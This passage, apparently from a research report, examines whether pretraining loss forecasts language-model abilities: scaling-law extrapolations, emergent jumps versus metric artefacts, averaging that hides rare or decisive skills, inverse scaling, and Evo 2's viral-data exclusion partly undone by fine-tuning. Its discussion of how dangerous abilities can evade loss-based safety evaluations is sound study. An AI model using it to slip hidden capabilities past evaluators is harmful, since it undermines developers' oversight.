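Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy from parameters and data in a single step, the average error was above 30 points, against about 4 for the two-step method. The two teams used different formulas, but their tests also differed. Krajewski and colleagues predicted models with at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest ones they had fitted, and they dropped any result less than 5 points above guessing. Bhagia and colleagues predicted two models with about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest model in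 their ladder. The direct method has an advantage when the extrapolation is short and the small models already do fairly well. In longer extrapolations, loss provides information that accuracy doesn't, because it keeps falling while accuracy is still close to guessing.

Later work suggests that averaging a model's loss into one number discards some information that helps predict task accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's accuracy from its losses on individual tokens and its earlier scores. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for the usual method of fitting S-shaped curves.

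Direct forecasts do badly when the small models fail almost completely. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) studied a series of models on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. Models trained with less than 10^22 operations solved at most 2 percent of the problems, and a model trained with 10^23 solved 25.9 percent. A standard curve fitted to models of up to 10^22 operations predicted a score 12 points too low for the larger model, which used only ten times as many operations. Forecasts can also be far too high. For the Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition, a curve fitted to the two smallest predicted almost 100 percent for the model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 12 percent. Giving the small models part of the solution, so that they sometimes succeeded, reduced these errors to about 3 points.

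Loss on correct solutions did not reliably predict how models ranked on hard problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that solved less than 1 percent of AIME problems and ranked them by their loss on worked solutions. Agreement with the true ranking was 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For another seven models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, agreement was −0.05. One possible reason is that a hard problem can have many valid solutions, and a model's loss on one of them is weak evidence of whether it would find another.

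### How far ahead loss can forecast

The forecasts with measured errors cover very different distances:

| Forecast | Increase in compute | Tasks | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, direct | up to 6.7 times | short questions, school mathematics, coding | 1.5 |
| Krajewski and colleagues, two-step | up to 6.7 times | the same | 4.4 to 4.7 |
| Bhagia and colleagues, two-step | about 80 to 200 times | eight multiple-choice tests | about 4 |
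| van Adrichem and colleagues, standard curve | 10 times | school mathematics, small models near zero | 12 |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, standard curve | 1,000 times | the same | 13 |

Loss predicts accuracy best on short multiple-choice questions about knowledge and common sense, when small models already do better than guessing. If the training data and recipe stay the same, forecasts for these tests are off by around 4 points on average across a hundredfold increase in compute, though a few miss by much more. Forecasts are more reliable for tests with many questions. OpenBookQA, which has only 500, was among the hardest for Bhagia and colleagues to forecast, while the much larger MMLU and HellaSwag were among the easiest. There is much less evidence that long-range forecasts work for coding and multi-step mathematics, and it depends on small models succeeding at least some of the time.

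Changing the training data can make a forecast wrong even when compute is fixed. When Krajewski and colleagues trained only on C4 web text, their models still improved predictably on general questions but did no better than chance on code and mathematics. Post-training is another source of error. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that it can change task results substantially without changing pretraining compute. The main forecasts from loss cover only base models.

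Loss is often a poor predictor of success on tests for dangerous abilities. For example, breaking into a computer network takes many steps, and an attacker can succeed in more than one way. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that forecasts based on task-specific loss need a closed set of answers, which such a test does not have. If every small model also fails the test completely, a developer can forecast the next model's loss quite precisely but has no measured successes from which to estimate how success depends on loss.

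## Are sudden jumps in ability an effect of the metric?

In 2022, researchers at Google and several other institutions collected dozens of tests on which models scored no better than chance up to a certain size, then much better at the next size up. If such jumps are real, a company could train its next model and find that it has a dangerous ability that earlier models showed no sign of. If the jumps come from how evaluators scored the tests, a different metric would have shown the ability growing all along.

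### Abilities that smaller models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a graph of test scores against training compute, the scores for an emergent ability stay flat at the level of guessing for a long stretch, then rise well above it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

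"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes among its examples arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. The models had to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until about 10^23 operations and 68 billion parameters.

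Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained with about 5 × 10^23 operations, also did no better than chance. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, beat chance without a major change of architecture, so GPT-3's failure did not mean that this type of model couldn't do the task.

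The size at which an ability appears also differs between families of models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. A size limit that kept an ability out of one family might therefore not keep it out of another.

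### Falling loss behind a flat score

Wei and colleagues knew that the choice of metric might matter. In an appendix, they compared LaMDA's score with its loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks on which the score had jumped. Three of the tasks required a written answer (modified arithmetic, transcription from the phonetic alphabet, and unscrambling words), and the other three were multiple choice. If the loss fell while the score was flat, the small models were improving in a way that the score missed, whereas a flat loss meant they weren't improving.

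Loss fell on all six tasks. On the written tasks, LaMDA models with up to 27 billion parameters got almost everything wrong, but within that range, larger models gave the correct answers more probability than smaller ones.

That result seems to support the view that the jumps come from the metric, but two details complicate it. On the written tasks, the loss curve bent where the score began to rise sharply, so the underlying improvement seems to have sped up there too. On the multiple-choice tasks, loss fell on the wrong options as well as the right one, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The average probabilities of right and wrong options diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose. Below that scale, the less extreme probabilities lowered the loss without making the models better at picking the right option.

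Wei and colleagues also rescored three written tasks with metrics that give credit for partly correct answers, and the jumps remained. They concluded that all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

### How a long answer can hide progress

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metric could explain much more. They start from a model whose loss per token, L, falls smoothly as the number of parameters grows. The model gives the correct token a probability of

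p = e^(−L)

which also rises smoothly. Now suppose that the answer is n tokens long and the scorer accepts only an exact match. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of an exact match = p^n = e^(−nL)

A score that counts wrong tokens instead has an expected value of about n(1 − p), which changes in proportion to the error rate.

| Probability that each token is right | Exact match, 10 tokens | Exact match, 100 tokens | Expected wrong tokens in 100 |
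|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.0000000002 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1 |

When p, the chance of getting each token right, rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the number of wrong tokens falls by a factor of ten, while the chance of getting all 100 tokens right rises from 3 in 100,000 to more than 1 in 3. An evaluator with 1,000 test questions would probably record no successes at p = 0.90 and about 370 at p = 0.99.

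Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent. For a model that samples its answers, the formula holds without independence, because token probabilities multiply anyway, as in the calculation of compressed size. The formula is approximate because it uses one value of p for every token and every question. Suppose p is 1 on half the questions and 0.80 on the other half, with ten-token answers. The average p is 0.90, so the formula gives 35 percent exact matches, but the true figure is 55 percent.

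Multiple-choice tests can hide progress too, since a rising probability on the right option earns nothing until it overtakes every wrong one.

Exact-match scoring alone does not make a jump sharp. For the chance of an exact match to rise from 1 percent to 50 percent, the model's total loss on the answer has to fall from 4.6 nats to 0.69, a factor of 6.6, however long the answer is. At the rate Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text, that would take tens of billions of times as many parameters. Loss on arithmetic can fall much faster, because a sum has only one right answer, while ordinary text is partly unpredictable. But the speed of the jump then depends largely on how fast the model improves at the task, which the metric doesn't explain.

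### The same outputs with a different score

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. First, they had GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped at the largest sizes. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

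They also generated more test questions and found that every model scored above chance. The earlier zeros had come from tests too small to detect rare successes. For instance, if answers are ten tokens long and p is 0.60, the success rate is 0.6 percent, and a test of 100 questions is more likely than not to show no successes. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts.

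The outputs were the same under both scores, which is good evidence that the metric can produce the appearance of a jump. It is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement was smooth. The researchers had only four data points, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so they can't rule out a steep rise in that gap.

In their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed BIG-Bench. They argue that an ability that really appears suddenly should do so under any reasonable metric. Using a formula for how abruptly scores rise, they found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a list that Wei had annotated by hand, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used each metric, since a widely used metric would show many jumps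 anyway. But BIG-Bench often scores the same task with several metrics, and metrics other than these two rarely showed a jump.

Because LaMDA's outputs were public, the researchers could rescore them with a different metric. When they replaced multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

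In the third test, they deliberately created jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. Requiring a model to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row had a similar effect. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

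Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities and that they dispute only some of the reported cases. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, went further in an article publicising the work, writing that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable".

The experiments don't show that the jumps could have been predicted, because they rescored models after the jumps were already known. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a sudden improvement, or when. Wei likewise argued in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that emergence matters because it is hard to predict by extending the curves from smaller models. To predict a jump, someone has to choose a smooth score in advance, forecast it, and work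 out what it implies for success on the whole task.

### A threshold in the loss

Some jumps remain when the metric is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with the same architecture and tokenizer on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted the models' scores against pretraining loss because model size had become a poor predictor of ability. For example, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model had beaten the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less compute.

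The main experiment used models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested on 12 datasets about every 43 billion tokens. On each dataset, the results from all three models fell on the same curve of score against loss. On eight datasets, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, the mathematics test GSM8K, the Chinese exam C-Eval and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, all three models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores gradually rose.

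Du and colleagues checked whether accuracy was hiding earlier progress by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. On both measures, the models were still no better than chance until they reached the threshold.

The Brier score takes some care to interpret. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. On a test with four options, a model that always gives each option 0.25 scores

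0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A model that always puts all its probability on option A gets a Brier score of 0 when A is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5. A model that spreads its probability evenly across the options gets 0.75, a much better score because lower is better, though neither model identifies the correct answer more often than chance. In these experiments, the Brier score improved before the loss fell to 2.2, but it was still no better than 0.75.

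Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results. The four tasks on which the jumps had disappeared had two, two, four and five answer options. If Schaeffer's team divided each Brier score by the number of options, uniform guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16. Only the largest LaMDA model beat those scores, so the smaller ones could have been improving without learning to choose the right answers. However, the division is a guess based on how low the published scores are.

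From these results, Du and colleagues derive a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With η for the threshold,

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as the loss falls. With the amount of training text fixed, Hoffmann's formula for loss reduces to L = L∞ + (P₀/P)^α, where L∞, P₀ and α are constants. A model therefore has to reach a size of

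P = P₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

before its score rises above chance. This accounts for jumps with size as a special case. It also explains why better-trained models can gain an ability at smaller sizes, since more training text gets a model to the same loss with fewer parameters.

Scores climb gradually once loss falls below 2.2, so the curves bend at that threshold rather than jump. A forecast based only on models with loss above 2.2 would still fail. The value 2.2 is specific to this training text and tokenizer, so it can't serve as a general warning level. The researchers also caution that larger models may not have any further thresholds.

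They also used the continuous scores only on the two exams. On GSM8K, a model must write out several steps but gets credit only for the right final answer, so the p^n explanation could still account for the flat stretch there. On the exams, models may fail simply because they have not learned to answer with a letter. But the models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, so Du and colleagues attribute the difference between the tests to difficulty.

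### When identical training gives different results

Most of these graphs show only one training run at each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues repeated the runs with different random seeds, which set a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2026). In one experiment, they trained small models to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each size. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed.

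As the models got larger, the proportion of successful runs grew gradually, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Depending on the seed, the graph for a series of models could show a jump or a nearly straight line.

Suppose the chance that a model learns a skill is 10 percent at one size, 40 percent at the next and 80 percent at the third. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 43 percent chance (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8) of seeing two failures followed by a success. This pattern would look like a threshold at the third size, even though the probability rises steadily.

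An all-or-nothing score might have caused the split, so Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens. This score changes continuously, but it still showed two groups.

They then tried a half-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5. They replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random values and retrained it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most of the models scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10 percent MMLU questions, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20 percent, all 80 models scored around the guessing level or above it. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level with 10 percent.

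The loss on MMLU answers also split into two groups, with a probability below 0.1 percent of this happening by chance, according to a statistical test. Loss on the training text had a single smooth peak, so an evaluator looking only at that loss would have seen no sign that the runs fell into two groups.

The experiment mostly shows how small, partly reset models relearn an answer format. It doesn't measure how much a frontier model's dangerous abilities depend on luck, and training a frontier model 80 times to find out would cost far too much. It also doesn't contradict Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss have equal scores, because only three of their models crossed the threshold, too few to reveal a split in scores.

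Zhao and colleagues did find a real minimum size. In the addition experiment, no single-layer model learned to handle longer numbers, however wide it was. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, but most runs at that size still failed. If dangerous abilities behave the same way, the first model in which evaluators find one may be much larger than the smallest model that can have it.

### Sudden changes during training

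Researchers have also looked for jumps by following a single model through training. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a tiny model (3.6 million parameters) to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They used five seeds and regularly sampled 30,000 characters of output. Around epochs 230 to 250 of 600 (an epoch is one pass through the training text), the model went from mostly producing fragments to producing words. The average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, while the number of different misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply. The ordinary loss curves showed no transition.

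Hong and Hong also examined how regularly correct words appeared. They divided the output into windows of 21 words and counted the correct words in each. If correct words appear at random and independently, the variance of the counts is about equal to their mean. After the transition, the variance was lower than the mean, so correct words appeared more evenly than they would by chance. Hong and Hong regard the agreement between several measures as evidence of a real reorganisation inside the model.

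However, all of these measures depend on whether a string counts as a word, which is all-or-nothing. If the model gets each letter right with probability p, it gets a three-letter word right with probability of roughly p³. In one case, the model mostly produced "y" at first, then briefly "yo", and finally "you", which is about what we would expect if it were gradually getting better at predicting letters. The experiment shows that a smooth loss curve can accompany a marked change in output, but it doesn't rule out the explanation Schaeffer and colleagues gave for GPT-3.

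Jumps in the loss itself are harder to attribute to scoring. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes small transformers trained on simple algorithmic tasks, such as adding up the numbers in a moving window. Their loss stayed almost constant for a long time and then suddenly dropped. The models were already making progress before the drop. Their attention, which determines how much each position in the text draws on the others, was gradually moving towards the pattern that solves the task.

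*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, during training and as models get larger. The researchers intervened on a few attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and could bring out an ability in a pretrained model before it would have appeared naturally.

### Smooth totals and sudden parts

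Loss can fall smoothly while particular skills improve suddenly. Eric Michaud and colleagues have proposed that language models learn many separate skills abruptly, and that averaging over all these skills produces the smooth curves in scaling laws. Schaeffer and colleagues called the idea very interesting and said that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly while others owe their jumps to the metric. Researchers don't yet know whether real language models learn this way, but the possibility makes a smooth average weak evidence against sudden changes in individual skills.

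The disagreement is therefore about how many jumps are of each kind. The GPT-3 arithmetic results show that accuracy can jump without a sudden change in the model, while Du and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found jumps that remain under a continuous score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, takes a similar view. It adds that researchers still don't know which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in those workings.

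### Early warning and completed harm

For safety, it matters whether evaluators could have predicted the ability. In the earlier task that needs 100 correct tokens, exact matches remain too rare for most tests to detect while p rises from 0.80 to 0.90, but the expected number of wrong tokens halves from 20 to 10. An evaluator tracking wrong tokens would know that the model was approaching success and could calculate that p must reach about 0.993 for a success rate of 50 percent. This advantage of continuous scores could give a developer time to prepare safeguards.

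The harm may still arrive suddenly, because an attacker can sometimes do damage only when the whole task works. An exploit that is 99 percent correct may not give access to any computer, and one wrong step can ruin a laboratory procedure. A smooth score measures how close the model is to success, but in such cases the all-or-nothing score matches the danger, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the jump as an artefact of the metric.

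Sometimes partial success is dangerous too. An expert who receives a protocol with one mistake may correct it, while a novice may not notice it. The same model could then be a serious risk at p = 0.90 if an expert uses it, but only at p = 0.99 if a novice does. A metric for dangerous abilities should therefore specify who is using the model, what help they have, and what the model has to produce.

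An agent's success rate is also hard to predict from a smooth score because agents can check their work. If each of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.98 and any mistake causes failure, the whole task succeeds 13 percent of the time. If the agent catches and repairs half its mistakes, the success rate is 37 percent. A forecast that ignores these repairs will underestimate the danger. For the same average error rate, the success rate is also higher than the simple estimate when errors tend to occur together. The smooth score must also track the ability in question, and loss on worked solutions did not do this reliably for hard mathematics problems.

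If an ability behaves like the exam results reported by Du and colleagues, even the continuous scores stay at chance until the model crosses the threshold, so they give no early warning. If it behaves like the addition task, testing one model shows whether that model has the ability, but provides little evidence about whether another training run at the same scale would produce it. A developer who finds no dangerous ability in one model therefore can't safely assume that a retrained version of the same size will be equally safe.

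Internal measurements might help predict abilities when scores do not. In the algorithmic tasks, attention changed before the loss fell, and the experiments with attention heads brought out abilities early. But the researchers already knew which ability they were looking for. To get warning of a dangerous ability this way, evaluators would need to recognize its internal precursors before any model has the ability.

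## Can loss reveal one specific dangerous ability?

General loss covers every subject in the held-out text, so evaluators do not need to know in advance which ability to look for, as they do with internal measurements. But because general loss is an average, a model can learn a great deal about one rare subject without detectably changing it.

### How much an average hides

Suppose a hazardous subject accounts for 1 token in every 100,000 of the held-out text. With w for that share, the overall loss is

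L = w × L_hazard + (1 − w) × L_rest

where L_hazard is the loss on the hazardous tokens and L_rest is the loss on everything else. If L_hazard falls by a full nat and nothing else changes, the overall loss falls by 0.00001 × 1 = 0.00001 nats.

A full nat is a large improvement, since it makes each correct token about 2.7 times as probable on average and a ten-token phrase about 22,000 times as probable. Yet under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a model with an overall loss of 2 nats would get the same 0.00001 reduction from 0.007 percent more parameters. Even if the model went from a loss of 3 nats on the subject to perfect prediction, its overall loss would fall by only 0.00003.

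Detecting such a change would take about 40 billion tokens of text, assuming that the difference between two models' losses has a standard deviation of 1 nat from token to token and that a difference of 0.00001 nats must be twice the standard error to count. Even a precise measurement would not show where the change came from. An improvement of 0.001 nats on 1 percent of the text, such as recipes or sports reports, would lower the average loss by the same amount. The overall loss can also fall while the loss on the hazardous subject rises.

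General loss could still be a rough guide if models improved at rare subjects in step with everything else, but this stops being true whenever developers add or remove text on a particular subject.

### The tokens that decide whether a solution works

Averaging causes a similar problem within a single document. In a working program, most tokens are easy to predict or could be different without doing any harm, like the names of variables. A few determine whether the program works. Take an invented solution of 1,000 tokens, of which five are decisive:

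| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on the other 995 tokens | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Probability of each decisive token | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average loss on the whole solution | 0.498 | 0.489 |
| Chance of getting all five decisive tokens right | 59% | 0.001% |

Model B has the lower loss, but its solutions almost never work. If its probability on each decisive token rose to 0.9, its chance of success would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 59 percent, while its average loss would fall by only 0.011 nats. That decrease is about half the difference in loss between the two models that is due to wording.

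The example assumes that only one choice works at each decisive point. When several choices work, loss on a reference solution can also make a model look less capable than it is.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, discuss a version of this problem in long texts. They credit Fang and colleagues (2025) with the argument that averaging over thousands of tokens can hide the useful signal. Fang's team proposed a replacement for perplexity that uses far fewer tokens. Evaluators applying the same idea to a dangerous ability would need to know which tokens are decisive. They can check this in a program by changing a token and rerunning the tests, but for a laboratory procedure they would need an expert's judgement.

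### A wrong answer with almost no loss

Veličković's team at Google DeepMind proved that a model can get an answer wrong even when its average loss on the correct answer is arbitrarily close to zero. The proof concerns the simple task of copying a string of zeros and ones.

It relies on a theorem by Pasten and colleagues (2025) that covers transformers with most of the common methods of encoding position. The theorem shows that such a model gives nearly the same output probabilities for two long inputs of equal length if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions.

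Suppose a model confidently copies a string of N zeros, however large N is. If we change the last zero to a one and put a stop symbol after the string, as the task requires, the new string differs from the old one in only one position. When N is large enough, the model therefore writes N zeros for both. Its copy of the new string is wrong, but its loss on the correct copy is high at only one position.

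Suppose N is 1,000 and the model gives the final one a probability of 0.001 but makes almost no error elsewhere. The mistake adds 6.9 nats to the total loss, so the average loss is 0.0069 nats and the perplexity is 1.007. More generally, if the model copies the original string with a confidence of at least 1 − γ at every position, then for any positive margin there are strings it gets wrong on which its average loss is less than −ln(1 − γ) plus that margin. At 99 percent confidence, −ln(1 − γ) is about 0.01 nats.

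Veličković and colleagues observed the effect in a small transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits and in Google's open language model Gemma 3 4B. As the strings got longer, the probability of the final 1 fell sharply, while the average losses on the two strings converged. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes tried to end its answer early. They also proved that the training signal from the miscopied string fades as its loss approaches zero, so more training of the same kind would do little to correct the error.

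The proof shows that such strings must exist for any model that can copy one string at every length, but not how often they come up in practice. For safety evaluation, the result mainly means that no average loss above zero is low enough to guarantee that a long answer is right.

### Confidence and accuracy

Averaging is not the only problem. Even on a single yes-or-no question, loss combines how often a model is right with how confident it is. To separate the two, Veličković and colleagues consider a model that always gives its preferred answer the same probability, 1 − γ. If the preferred answer is right in a fraction a of cases, the model's loss is

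L = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

An equal-perplexity curve shows the combinations of confidence and accuracy that give the same loss. If two models are both 60 percent confident in every answer, one that is right half the time has a loss of 0.714, and one that is right 90 percent of the time has a loss of 0.551. The table shows how accurate a more confident model has to be to match each loss.

| Confidence of the new model | Accuracy needed to match the 50% model | Accuracy needed to match the 90% model |
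|---|---|---|
| 70% | 57.9% | 77.0% |
| 80% | 64.6% | 76.3% |
| 90% | 72.3% | 79.7% |
| 95% | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| 99% | 84.7% | 88.2% |

A model that is right 80 percent of the time with 99 percent confidence has a higher loss than one that guesses at random with 60 percent confidence. A model can also become more confident, drop from 90 to 80 percent accuracy, and end up with a slightly lower loss. As confidence approaches certainty, the accuracy needed to reach a given loss approaches 100 percent, because a single completely confident mistake makes the loss infinite.

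Loss penalises overconfidence, which is useful to anyone who relies on a model's probabilities. But an attacker who can test the model's preferred answer needs only accuracy. If the more accurate of two models is also more overconfident, ranking them by loss could place the more dangerous one second.

To see how often this happens, the researchers trained a small transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They saved a copy every 100 training steps, up to 5,000, and compared each copy's loss with its accuracy. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, the correlation was −0.94, so copies with lower loss were nearly always more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was +0.31. The most accurate copy on the long strings had one of the worst losses and was among the most confident.

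This result comes from one small model, on a task that transformers are known to do poorly when the strings get longer. Still, the change from short to long strings resembles a problem in safety testing, where evaluators measure loss on existing text but a dangerous task may require something that no existing text contains.

### People predict text badly

A language model can predict text better than people do and still perform worse than them on other tasks. In 2022, models were still worse than people at many tasks, including answering questions and writing code. But Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that models were better at the task their training directly rewarded.

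In one study, 60 people played a game in which they read a passage from the web and guessed each next token. Over 18,530 guesses, the average player was right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3 scored 56 percent on the same text, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they scored between 26 and 32 percent.

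Perplexity was harder to measure, because nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens. In a second game, players saw two candidate tokens, one from the real text and one generated by a model, and judged how likely each was to be real. The researchers used these judgements to estimate human perplexity, which was worse than that of GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. They caution that people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities and that the game allowed only 11 answers. Unfamiliar tokens may also have put players at a disadvantage in both games. When the researchers counted only whole words in the guessing game, the gap between players and models shrank considerably.

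People nevertheless wrote more coherent text than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor must weigh all the plausible ones. Prediction also rewards broad knowledge of names and facts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly argues that models may have predicted better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that they could still be poor at planning.

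Models have since caught up with people on many of the tasks that made the contrast striking. The comparison is still relevant to arguments from high loss, because a competent virologist would probably predict the next token of a virology paper less accurately than a small language model would. It is less useful for comparing two language models, which have much more in common with each other than either has with a person.

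### Tasks that got worse as loss fell

On some tasks, larger language models with lower loss did worse than smaller ones. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks and tested entries on models trained with 10^18 to 10^23 operations. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11, though none qualified for the top two prize levels.

One winning task told models to repeat a sentence exactly, including an error such as a misspelled word. Small models usually did so, while larger ones more often corrected the error. Another task asked for a phrase that began like a famous quotation but ended differently. In ordinary text, the familiar ending almost always follows the familiar beginning, so a model that predicts text better will tend to give that ending a higher probability, which the instruction has to counteract. McKenzie and colleagues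 attributed other failures to models imitating bad reasoning from their training text, doing an easier task instead of the real one, or following misleading examples in the prompt.

Before the contest's final paper came out, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) retested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores fell steadily on only four tasks. On six, they fell and then rose, and on one they rose throughout. When the prompt included one solved example, scores no longer fell steadily on any of those four. The researchers suggest that medium-sized models learn to do the easier, distracting task and larger ones learn to ignore it, but did not test this.

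The recovery was incomplete, and on several tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest. On one task in the contest, scores followed the opposite pattern, first improving and then declining. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that even the direction of a trend in smaller models may not hold for larger ones. So an evaluator who sees a dangerous ability weaken as loss falls can't assume it will keep weakening.

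### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The obvious way to avoid dilution is to measure loss only on text about the hazardous subject. This would make the full nat in the first example easy to see. The best-documented safety case that relied partly on this kind of measurement concerns a DNA model rather than a language model.

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes a model that predicts DNA one letter at a time. DNA has four letters, so a model that guessed evenly would have a perplexity of 4. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, developed Evo 2 with several partners and made its weights public in 2025. The training data covered organisms of every kind, but the developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants). They did not want a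 public model to help anyone design or alter viruses that cause disease in people.

The developers checked whether leaving out the viruses had worked. Evo 2 had high perplexity on the excluded genomes, which they took to show that it modelled them poorly. They also ran two task-based tests. The probabilities Evo 2 gave to mutated viral proteins did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins worked, and its attempts to generate proteins from human viruses were essentially random. Arc Institute's public announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, stated that the scientists had ensured the model "would not return productive answers" to questions about these pathogens, but the technical paper warned that further training might get around the exclusion.

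Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, independently tested the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They found that further training could quickly restore some of what the developers had left out. For some groups of viruses, perplexity fell to the level of harmless sequences from the original training data. For others, it fell only part of the way or did not fall significantly.

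The results on mutations are more damaging to the argument from high loss. The original Evo 2's probabilities had a correlation of 0.034 with the measured effects of mutations. Further training raised this to 0.164, close to the result for ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not removed these viruses from its training data. But a simple predictor using the original model's internal representations already reached 0.159. The original model therefore contained much of the relevant information even though its perplexity on these viruses was high.

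Wei, Che and colleagues found something similar when they predicted how severe different influenza strains are in mice. Predictions based on the original model's internal representations had a correlation of up to 0.46 with the measured values. Further training cut the perplexity on influenza sharply but improved the best correlation by only about 5 percent. They conclude that perplexity may not be a suitable proxy for this kind of hidden knowledge.

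These correlations do not show that Evo 2 can design a virus. The researchers ran the same tests on a language model that had never been trained on DNA. Evo 2 did 53 percent better on mutations and 77 percent better on influenza, which implies that the language model scored about 0.10 and 0.26. A good part of the correlation therefore required no knowledge of genomes. The influenza test also had only 369 examples, all from one type of virus. The researchers describe Evo 2's current abilities as limited and not readily exploitable.

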